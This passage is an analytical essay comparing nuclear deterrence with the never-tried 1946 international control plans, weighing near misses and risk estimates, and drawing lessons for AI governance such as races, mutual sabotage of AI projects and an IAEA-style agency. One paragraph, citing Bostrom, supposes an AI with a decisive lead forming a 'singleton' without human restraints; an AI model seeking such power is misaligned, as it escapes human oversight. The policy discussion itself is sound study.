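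The centrifuge made these small sources matter. Groves assumed in 1945 that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, and a plant whose waste is still 0.3 percent uranium-235 recovers about 4 of them. Inspectors now count 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb, which therefore takes about six tonnes of natural uranium. The phosphate plant would handle that amount in about three weeks.

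The Authority could have responded by extending its ban from mines to the equipment that extracts uranium from other ores. But that equipment is a small chemical unit inside a large legal factory, so inspectors would have had to search fertilizer plants, gold mines and oil works in every country. Barnard and colleagues had themselves called a thorough inspection of all phases of a nation's industry "an unbearable burden". A state that wanted hundreds of bombs would still have had trouble hiding the work, but by the 1970s one that wanted only two or three might have managed it. Even that many would have been a great advantage if no other state had any.

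## Whether the absence of nuclear war shows that deterrence was the better choice

Nobody learned whether the proposed Atomic Development Authority could have caught a state with two or three hidden bombs, because the great powers relied on the threat of retaliation instead. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and many people conclude from this that governments chose well. They are assuming that the fear of retaliation prevented a war, that luck played little part, and that the Authority would have done worse.

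### The long peace

In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades since 1945 the "long peace". The great powers had fought two world wars within 31 years, but the two strongest then spent four decades as enemies without fighting each other. Gaddis attributed this partly to nuclear weapons, and also to the division of the world between two dominant powers, reconnaissance satellites, and unwritten rules that both sides learned to follow. In a passage that E-International Relations quotes, he asked whether it was "stretching things a bit" to call a period of devastating limited wars peace.

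Avey (2023) traces the argument for nuclear peace back to Viner, who speculated in November 1945 that the prospect of atomic war might make statesmen and their peoples "determined to avoid war". In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) argued that governments are careless when they expect to win with few losses, as Britain and France were when they blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s. Nuclear weapons make the possible losses so great that even a careless government hesitates. Waltz also argued that they let a country feel safe without taking territory from its neighbours, which removes a common reason for war.

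But Waltz listed nuclear weapons as only one of two forces for peace. The other was that when there are only two great powers, each knows who threatens it, whereas several powers can misjudge one another's strength and alliances. The political scientist John Mearsheimer agreed in 1990 and added a third force, the rough military equality of the two sides. The United States and the Soviet Union would have been the two strongest countries even without the bomb, so on this view the bomb deserves only part of the credit for the peace.

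### Whether the bomb was needed

John Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), argued that the peace would probably have held without nuclear weapons. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and nobody who remembered it wanted another. The two countries able to start a new world war had won the last one and were fairly content with the result. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over open war with strong states. Both governments believed, especially after Korea, that a small war could easily grow into a large one.

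Mueller thought American industry would have deterred Stalin by itself. During the war the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and enough food to give every Soviet soldier more than half a pound a day. If Soviet troops had overrun western Europe, the Soviet Union would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large gains and no way to stop the Americans from mobilizing. Mueller compared nuclear war to a jump from the 50th floor and a repeat of the Second World War to a jump from the 5th, since the higher jump is more frightening but almost nobody who enjoys life would choose either.

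Robert Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), replied that most Germans and Japanese had survived the Second World War, and many had prospered afterward. A conventional war also leaves one side some hope of winning quickly, as Germany did in 1940 and Israel in 1967, and its leaders can negotiate if the war goes badly. A nuclear war could destroy both sides within hours. Jervis added that contented states can still fight, because the steps one takes to protect itself may frighten the other. Nuclear weapons reduce this danger, since neither side can expect an all-out war to make it safer.

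Jervis had the stronger argument about crises, in which leaders had to consider what might happen within hours. But he agreed with Mueller that neither side had much to gain from war and that Hitler had been exceptional in his willingness to risk one. Nuclear weapons therefore probably made an already unlikely war less likely, though nobody can measure by how much. Mueller later called the belief that the weapons had prevented a third world war "a grand counterfactual" in the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, but his own claim is also a counterfactual.

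Some scholars doubt that the peace was unusual enough to need a special explanation. The political scientist Jack Levy had calculated from the record of the previous five centuries that the chance of 44 years without a war between leading states was about 0.005. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, counted peaceful years instead of wars. Pairs of major powers had 2,660 consecutive years of peace between 1816 and 2000, which contained 881 overlapping stretches of 42 years, the length they used for the long peace. They concluded that such a stretch between two major powers was not especially rare.

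Their method makes long peaces look more common than they are. The 125 years of peace between Britain and France account for 84 of the 881 stretches, although they are a single case. One of their comparison periods also ends in 1913, the year before the First World War. Their point about Korea is better. American, British and French troops fought Chinese troops there, so if China counts as a major power, the long peace began only in 1953.

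### What 77 years without a war can show

The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have both had atomic weapons since 1949. If each year carried the same independent risk p of nuclear war, the chance of getting through 77 years without one would be (1 − p)^77.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no war, 1949–2026 | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
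| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 3% | 10% | 95% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

A yearly risk of 5 percent is hard to believe after 77 years without nuclear war, and 3 percent is doubtful. But such a record is only about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent as if it is 1 percent. Someone who initially thought these two risks equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 67 percent. That leaves about a one-in-three chance that the yearly risk is 1 percent, which would make a nuclear war in the next century more likely than not.

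The risk was not constant. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If the risk was one in three in 1962 and 0.1 percent in every other year, the chance of getting through the whole period without war was still about 62 percent, so the absence of nuclear war is compatible with one extremely dangerous crisis.

People can also observe the record only if they survive. Suppose half of all nuclear wars would leave nobody to study the record. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, 46 percent of possible histories have no war and 27 percent have a war with survivors, so 63 percent of the histories with observers have no war. With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the figure is 96 percent. Observers are then only about one and a half times as likely to see a record without war under the lower risk as under the higher one, instead of twice as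 likely. Philosophers disagree about whether to make this correction, and it is small if most nuclear wars would leave many survivors.

Engineers face a similar problem when they assess the risk of a meltdown in a reactor that has never had one. They estimate how often each part fails and combine the results, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. The cryptographer Martin Hellman wants governments to apply this method to deterrence, but he notes that crises vary in how dangerous they are, whereas a cooling pump either works or fails. The best available evidence about the steps that could lead to a nuclear war comes from occasions when one seemed close.

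### The near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The American commanders did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its batteries were almost flat, and the crew were suffering from heat and bad air. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. According to Orlov, Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him. Other Soviet officers dispute parts of this account, and no known document shows how close Savitsky came to firing.

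The same day, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Soviet territory because of a navigational error. Jervis quotes Kennedy's reaction: "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word." Jervis uses the incident to show that Kennedy feared human error more than Soviet intentions.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off and missile crews went on higher alert, but within minutes officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. A faulty computer chip caused more false warnings in June 1980.

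Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alarm. Most of the detail comes from Petrov and a retired Soviet general. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and had he reported a real attack, his superiors could still have overruled him or waited for radar. But relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

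On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the device for authorizing a launch, for the first time. The rocket soon proved to be heading away from Russia. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin came near a decision to launch, because one rocket in a period of good relations hardly looked like the start of a war.

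### Safeguards and luck

Defenders of deterrence can reply that someone or something stopped the danger every time. In 1979 independent sensors showed that the warning was false, and American leaders could wait because their submarines would survive an attack. The historian Paul Schroeder rejected the idea that whatever can go wrong between states eventually will in *Does Murphy's Law Apply to History?* (The Wilson Quarterly, 1985). He thought the nuclear danger had tended to shrink in recent decades. But he wrote before the public knew about Petrov's alarm or the torpedo on B-59.

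Five incidents without a war are not enough to show that the safeguards were reliable. If each of the incidents of 1962, 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 had an even chance of causing a war, all five would have ended safely only about 3 percent of the time. If each had a 10 percent chance, all five would have ended safely 59 percent of the time. A 10 percent failure rate is therefore consistent with the record, though it would be far too high for nuclear weapons. Governments may also have kept other incidents secret, particularly in Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

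The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that safety measures can themselves cause accidents in a complicated system. During the Cuban crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence, and sounded the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm had been wired wrongly and sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway. The bomber that crashed in Greenland in 1968 was there to watch an American warning radar in case the Soviet Union destroyed it. If one of its bombs had exploded near the radar, the accident could have looked like a Soviet attack.

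The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* reviews Sagan's long debate with Waltz over whether more nuclear states would make war less likely. Waltz reasoned from what sensible governments want, whereas Sagan studied what large organizations do when their parts interact in unplanned ways. The accidents Sagan found show that safeguards failed more often than officials admitted. None of them led to a nuclear explosion, and they do not show how often such failures would lead to war.

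Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, complains that scholars have failed to account for the role of luck, though political and military leaders have long acknowledged it. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, he argues that overconfidence in the ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. Hatfield, in *Luck in war*, recalls that McNamara, defense secretary during the Cuban crisis, said both sides had "lucked out". Arkhipov's presence is a good example of such luck, if Orlov's account is right, because four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba and he could have been on any of them.

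Jervis uses Schelling's phrase "the threat that leaves something to chance" for the possibility that a crisis might escalate even though neither side wants it to. That possibility made Kennedy and Khrushchev careful, and it would be difficult to remove the risk while keeping the caution it produces. If leaders knew they could control every crisis, there might be fewer accidents, but leaders might be more reckless.

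### What the peace cost

The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. As Brodie had expected, governments kept building long after they had enough to destroy each other's cities, although some theorists of what Avey calls the "nuclear revolution" had concluded that secure retaliation should make arms races pointless.

*Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings Institution study edited by Stephen Schwartz, estimated that the United States spent about 5.5 trillion dollars on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 prices, or almost 100 billion dollars a year. Only about 7 percent went on the bombs themselves. Most of the rest went on aircraft, missiles and submarines, and on systems to command them and defend against the enemy's. The Soviet Union also spent heavily, from a much smaller economy. A few hundred protected missiles, enough to retaliate, would have been far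 cheaper, so much of this money was spent competing for an advantage.

Testing and producing nuclear weapons also killed people without a war. In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout from tests in Nevada would cause between 10,000 and 75,000 additional cases of thyroid cancer among Americans, most of them treatable. Plutonium production contaminated large areas around Hanford and the Soviet plant at Mayak.

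Gaddis also argued, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The New Cold War History* (1998), that nuclear weapons had stabilized the Cold War but had probably prolonged it. By the early 1960s western economies were thriving, and the Soviet Union had quarrelled with China and put down a revolt in Hungary, yet the conflict lasted almost thirty more years. If he was right, nuclear weapons also kept eastern Europeans under communist rule for longer.

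### The world with an Authority

To judge the choice, one has to compare the risks of deterrence with those of the plan that governments never tried. An Authority that worked would have had a low risk of nuclear war, because nobody would have had bombs ready. An Authority that collapsed might have left the great powers in a race to rearm, without the protected forces that later made waiting safe. The overall chance of war is:

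s × w + (1 − s) × c

Here s is the chance that the Authority would have lasted until today, w is the chance of nuclear war if it did, and c is the chance of nuclear war if it collapsed. With invented values of 50 percent for s, 2 percent for w and 40 percent for c, the total chance of war under the Authority is 21 percent. Over 77 years, deterrence has a 54 percent chance of war if the yearly risk is 1 percent and a 7 percent chance if it is 0.1 percent. The Authority is therefore safer than deterrence at the higher yearly risk but more dangerous at the lower one, and the absence of nuclear war so far is too little evidence to establish with any confidence which risk is closer to the truth.

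The size of the war matters as much as its probability. A war after the Authority collapsed might begin with a handful of bombs, while one in the 1980s could have involved thousands. Suppose the smaller war would kill 20 million people and the larger one 500 million. Expected deaths under the Authority are then 0.21 × 20 million, or about 4 million. Under deterrence, a yearly risk of 0.1 percent gives about 37 million expected deaths, even though nuclear war is less likely than under the Authority. A yearly risk of 0.01 percent gives just under 4 million, about the same as under the Authority. The absence of nuclear war gives almost no help in deciding between these two risks, because the chance of avoiding war would have been 93 percent with the higher risk and 99 percent with the lower one.

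The argument between Mueller and Jervis also affects the comparison. If Mueller is right, the Authority would have removed the bombs without making a conventional world war much more likely, but if Jervis is right, it might have removed an important reason for caution. If the chance of a conventional war that killed 50 million people were 20 percentage points higher under the Authority, that would add 10 million expected deaths. Such a war would probably have ended the Authority as well, as Brodie expected.

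Neither set of risks can be estimated well. Deterrence has only one history, which includes no nuclear war, and many of the records are still secret. The Authority has no history. The International Atomic Energy Agency has never owned the world's dangerous plants, and the experience of Iraq and North Korea concerns small states facing much stronger ones. The value of c would also have depended on when a collapse happened. Few countries could have built bombs quickly after a collapse in 1950, but many could have after one in 1975, some of them with centrifuges.

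The Soviet Union would probably have refused the access that the Authority needed, so a world in which Stalin agreed would have been less hostile than the real one, and deterrence would have been safer there too. If we compare that world with the actual Cold War, we wrongly credit the Authority with the better relations. If the American and Soviet governments had signed the plan while they distrusted each other as much as they did in 1946, the Authority would have been much more likely to collapse.

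## Reasons to commit early and reasons to wait, including in writing on AI

Officials in 1946 could not compare the Authority's risks with those of deterrence, because nobody knew how long deterrence would last or how a control system might fail. They could accept a far-reaching plan based on the facts they had, or wait and learn more. The table shows what the main plans and decisions required.

| Plan or decision | What it centralized | What had to be known | How states would check | Could states undo it? | What came of it |
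|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr's offer, 1944–45 | Nothing at first | Whether Stalin would answer sincerely | Open laboratories and industry | Mostly, since it gave away no designs | Roosevelt and Churchill refused |
| Acheson–Lilienthal plan, 1946 | Mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors | Where uranium was, and whether denaturing worked | The Authority's own staff | Yes, by seizing plants, with a year or more before bombs | Baruch rewrote it |
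| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The same dangerous work, and punishment without a veto | Also whether states would fight to punish | The same, starting with a uranium survey | Washington could leave cheaply, but Moscow could not make its mines secret again | Stalemate by 1948 |
| Ultimatum or preventive war, 1946–50 | Atomic weapons, in American hands | Where the Soviet plants were | Intelligence or occupation | No | Truman rejected it |
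| Fermi–Rabi pledge, 1949 | Nothing | Whether outsiders could detect tests | Sampling the air from outside | Yes | Truman never proposed it |
| Secure retaliation, from the 1950s | Nothing | How many weapons would survive an attack | Intelligence, later satellites | Partly | No nuclear war so far |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Inspection, and lawful weapons in five states | Whether inspectors could detect diversion in time | Accounts, seals, cameras and visits | Yes, with three months' notice | Nine nuclear-armed states |
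| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nothing | Whether satellites could see large radars | Satellites | Yes, with six months' notice | The United States left in 2002 |

The arrangements that took effect required much less access to a rival's territory than the 1946 plans, and governments could leave both treaties at short notice. The right to leave made the treaties easier to sign, but North Korea also used it to abandon the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

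### Reasons to commit early

In 1946 a world authority would have had to take over nine bombs and one country's nuclear plants. Forty years later it would have had to take over about 70,000 warheads in several countries, along with plutonium stocks that even honest governments could not measure exactly. Each year of building weapons also gave each side more secrets to protect from inspectors.

Governments were also unusually willing to listen. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the shock of a spectacular new weapon and a sense that ordinary politics had failed. The victors were already founding the United Nations and new economic institutions, and scientists were using their new prestige to campaign for international control. Such moods can pass quickly. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), an article on AI and international law, recalls that American international lawyers discussed an international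 air force in detail at their 1944 meeting, but enthusiasm had faded by the Dumbarton Oaks conference a few months later, where the Allies drafted the outline of the United Nations.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes an even shorter opportunity. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet. When news of fission became public in January 1939, Fermi, Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie each saw the possibility within about a week. In March, Szilard and Teller persuaded Fermi to accept a majority decision not to publish. The silence ended because one team, Joliot-Curie's, was not persuaded and published in March and April. On 29 April, German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

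Even so, 1946 was not a good moment for a bargain, because one side already had the bomb. Bohr had wanted to approach Moscow before then. Ord judges with hindsight that Bohr's plan had little downside, since Soviet spies were already obtaining the most advanced American secrets. But Roosevelt and Churchill did not know how much the spies had taken, and anyone who decides early has to judge the risks without hindsight. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, talks could have weakened American leverage, exposed the secret effort to buy up rich uranium ore and revealed how few bombs the United States had.

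The option of international control that existed in 1946 did not return. By the time ElBaradei proposed multinational control of enrichment in 2003, many countries had their own nuclear industries. The most visible result of his proposal was a reserve of reactor fuel.

### Reasons to wait

Early planners often rely on assumptions that turn out to be wrong, as the Acheson–Lilienthal board did with denaturing. Secrecy made this worse. Zaidi and Dafoe report that an American war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven, and that Truman was shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. Truman therefore did not know the size of the arsenal while his negotiators were discussing giving it up.

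Ord shows that caution can mean either waiting for better facts or taking precautions before they arrive. In 1939 Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would work and take precautions. Ord noticed the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety, where the conservative assumption was slow progress for AI researchers and fast progress for safety specialists.

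The main argument for waiting is that Washington and Moscow signed the agreements that lasted only after both had large arsenals. These agreements, the test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the missile-defence treaty of 1972, were also much narrower than the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

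The dates fit this argument, but they do not show whether waiting or asking for less made agreement possible. The Fermi–Rabi pledge and the test ban that Bush suggested in 1952 were both narrow and early, but Washington never offered either to Moscow, so a narrow limit might have been possible much sooner.

Governments could also attempt an early agreement and still negotiate limits later if the talks failed. Suppose a working world authority is worth 100 points, governments have a 10 percent chance of agreeing to one early, and the early design has a 40 percent chance of working. The early attempt alone is then worth 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4 points. If narrow limits later are worth 16 points and remain possible after early talks fail, trying first is worth 4 + 0.9 × 16 = 18.4 points, compared with 16 for waiting.

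In the remaining 6 percent of cases, governments adopt the authority and it collapses. If a collapse lowers the outcome by more than 40 points, waiting is better, because a 6 percent chance of losing 40 points cancels the gain of 2.4 points. The Acheson–Lilienthal board tried to limit this loss by spreading the plants among nations, but a race to rearm might still have followed. The actual talks failed before anyone adopted the plan, and their failure did not prevent the treaties of the 1960s.

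### Whether waiting was itself a commitment

Waiting would have kept the choice open only if both sides had stopped building. Stimson proposed this in September 1945, but neither government stopped. During the talks and the stalemate that followed, the American stockpile grew almost twentyfold, and the Soviet Union built its first bomb.

The weapons also gained supporters. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, each American military service tried to increase its share of atomic work at the expense of the others. In 1949 senior naval officers told Congress that the air force's plan for an "atomic blitz" could not win a war and was immoral. But they still wanted atomic weapons, carried by bombers on aircraft carriers and used against invading Soviet armies. The air force won the argument over money, but a country will find it hard to give up atomic weapons when both sides of such a dispute want them.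 Allies who relied on the American guarantee later had their own reasons to want the weapons kept.

Walker (2020), in a study of nuclear weapons and disarmament, lists lock-in, entrapment and path dependence among the terms social scientists use for strong, lasting resistance to change. The political scientist Matthew Rendall applies the idea to the bomb in *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, an online summary of his 2026 journal article. He argues that nuclear weapons were adopted and have survived partly because people disagreed at the start about whether these weapons threatened humanity's existence. He thinks the same may apply to AI.

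Lock-in was not complete, since South Africa gave up its bombs and the number of nuclear weapons in the world has fallen by more than 80 percent since 1986. But none of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers has given up all its weapons. By building while they talked, the American and Soviet governments committed themselves to pluralistic security, though neither had to build nearly as many weapons as it did. Vannevar Bush's proposal to delay the first thermonuclear test would have been real waiting, because it would have postponed the step that was hardest to reverse.

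### Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their 2021 history of the Baruch Plan to help people think about powerful new technologies, including AI. They conclude that radical plans can win serious support when a technology looks dangerous enough, but that this support may be shallow or cynical. Supporters of the same plan may want opposite things, so its advocates may need hard-headed realists on their side. Zaidi and Dafoe also expect secrecy to hamper policy and governments to muddle through on poor information, and they warn that preventive attack may gain support.

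Zaidi and Dafoe give equal attention to the ways in which AI is different.

| | Atomic energy in the 1940s | AI, as they saw it in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | States | Mainly private companies |
| Knowledge | States guarded it closely | International and largely public |
| Economic value | Unclear, with few sites | Already large and worldwide |
| Danger | Obvious after Hiroshima | Subtle, or seemingly fantastic |
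| Accidents | Probably easier to manage | Harder, because the systems are complex and adaptive |
| Checking compliance | Tests are visible, and controls on supplies disrupt little industry | Harder |
| Strategic value | Levels off with a secure second strike | No plateau in sight |

Nearly all these differences make international control harder for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe also saw some political advantages, since the great powers of 2021 knew more about one another than Truman and Stalin did, and their economic systems were less incompatible.

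The last difference in the table matters most. Because extra warheads had lost most of their value, Washington and Moscow could accept limits in 1972 without having equal arsenals. If each improvement in AI keeps adding to a country's power, the country that is behind will always have reason to worry about the gap, and the country ahead will have little reason to accept a limit. In that case, governments that put off an AI agreement until the race levels off, as the nuclear race partly did, may never reach one.

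AI may have a plateau even though nobody can see one, since few people saw one for atomic bombs in 1945. But Brodie found that one within months by counting cities, and nobody has a similarly simple argument about AI. Nuclear weapons may themselves create a plateau for AI. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would make it hard for even a very advanced AI to find submarines or make missile defences leak-proof, as some writers fear it could. If he is right, a nuclear-armed country that falls behind in AI could still deter an attack, though it might lose much of its wealth and influence.

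Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the 1940s are a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore advise readers to study how people formed beliefs and made decisions, and to put less weight on the fact that international control failed. The same warning limits the argument for waiting, which relies heavily on the order of events in one rivalry.

### Ord on the making of the bomb

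Ord had more cases, because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to develop a bomb. He could compare their programmes to see which obstacles were really difficult. For example, American and Soviet researchers abandoned centrifuges because they settled too early on a poor design, but small teams made centrifuges work after the war with minor changes. This is a reason to doubt early claims that a technology will always need huge factories, including the claim that powerful AI will always need huge data centres. However, the five programmes provide no evidence about how international control works, since none of the five countries tried it.

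According to Hatz, Ord also uses Soviet espionage to argue against leaving work on AI safety until just before a powerful system is ready. Rivals would stay close behind even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, so the leader would have little time to spare. Despite the espionage, Soviet workers still had to mine uranium and build reactors, and their bomb came four years after the American one. A thief who copied a finished AI model would need only enough computers to run it, so leaks could shorten an AI leader's lead more than they shortened the Americans'.

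### A lead that one country might use

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a project with a decisive lead would use it to create a "singleton", his word for a world with one decision-making power at the top. The United States might have done this during its nuclear monopoly by threatening to destroy other countries' atomic programmes, or by bargaining for a United Nations that alone held the bomb. Bostrom described the Baruch Plan as an attempt at the second, milder course. He thought an AI might lack many of the human reasons for holding back, such as moral scruples, dislike of risk and the difficulty of coordinating large organizations.

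The United States probably had too few bombs, and knew too little about Soviet targets, for its lead to be decisive, so American restraint is weak evidence of what a government or an AI with overwhelming power would do.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead in AI, spend part of its lead on safety and then oversee an international safety system from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that he assumes China would neither start a preventive war nor put up too damaging a resistance to American terms. The history of 1945 and 1946 supports their objection. Byrnes found that the American nuclear monopoly did not make Moscow more compliant, and Baruch's terms for international control gave Stalin grounds to refuse.

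American officials have used nuclear history in a similar way. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. They think China is not yet clearly racing for superintelligence, but that talk of a race could lead it to start.

### Sabotage in place of retaliation

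Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang used a different precedent, mutual assured destruction, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a country that tried to dominate through superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They also proposed keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors and strengthening American competitiveness.

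The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading because nuclear deterrence became more reliable as each side protected its weapons, whereas the threat of sabotage works only while data centres are easy to damage. A government that buried or scattered its data centres would therefore weaken the arrangement. Threatening a rival before it finishes a project is closer to Groves's policy of 1946 than to Brodie's, and it requires the kind of information that American planners lacked about Soviet plants.

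Critics also doubt that the threat is credible. Citing Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They are also unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. But they allow that a government might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. If so, the threat would be least credible early on, when sabotage would be safest, and most credible when little time was left.

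Supporters can answer that sabotage does not always lead to war. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting one. But it only delayed the programme, and delays would deter a government only if its rivals could keep causing them.

### An agency or a monopoly for AI

Other writers prefer an international body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) traces the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA to mid-2023, when its supporters included companies, academics, the Pope and the UN secretary-general. It answers the objection that AI is intangible by noting that developing an advanced model takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy. It also disputes the claim that governments agreed about nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI, arguing that the leading states already accept that AI could cause serious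 security problems.

Even wide agreement would not guarantee a strong agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gained broad inspection powers only after forty years. *Silicon Sovereigns* finds no political appetite for an AI agency even remotely as elaborate as the IAEA. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention an AI agency.

Several proposals would therefore control advanced computer chips the way inspectors control fissile material. Hatz reports that Baker, writing in 2023, thought this could make AI agreements about as easy to verify as past nuclear ones. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious, because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect, and because a trained model, unlike uranium, can be copied by anyone once it leaks. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence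 on widely available hardware. Chip controls might then weaken, as uranium controls did when centrifuges made small sources useful.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) follows Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace bargain by proposing to share the benefits of AI while restricting supplies to countries that stay outside the arrangement. India's 1974 test showed how a country can misuse peaceful nuclear help. A sharing scheme for AI would need limits on what recipients could do with the chips, which would raise the same problem of inspection that nuclear control did.

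Some writers go further and revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of a single international body for dangerous work. According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues think new technologies may require solutions as ambitious as those of 1946, though their own "NPT+" would let a limited number of states have advanced AI in return for following norms on its use and sharing its benefits. Rendall and colleagues reply that an AI monopoly would face some of the same obstacles that atomic control did. Boudreaux and colleagues take the Baruch Plan to show that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead. That lesson is sound, but fairer terms would not have removed Stalin's objection to foreign inspectors.

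*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft treaty articles and cites historical precedents for them. Its commentary notes that a precedent shows that governments can carry out a measure, not that the measure will work. By that standard the Baruch Plan proves very little, because governments never carried it out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows at least that most states will admit inspectors to their civil nuclear plants.

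Rendall and colleagues put more hope in joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if governments agree on nothing else. Nuclear history partly supports this. In a 2024 study described by Hatz, Jeffrey Ding examined American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information about its own systems.
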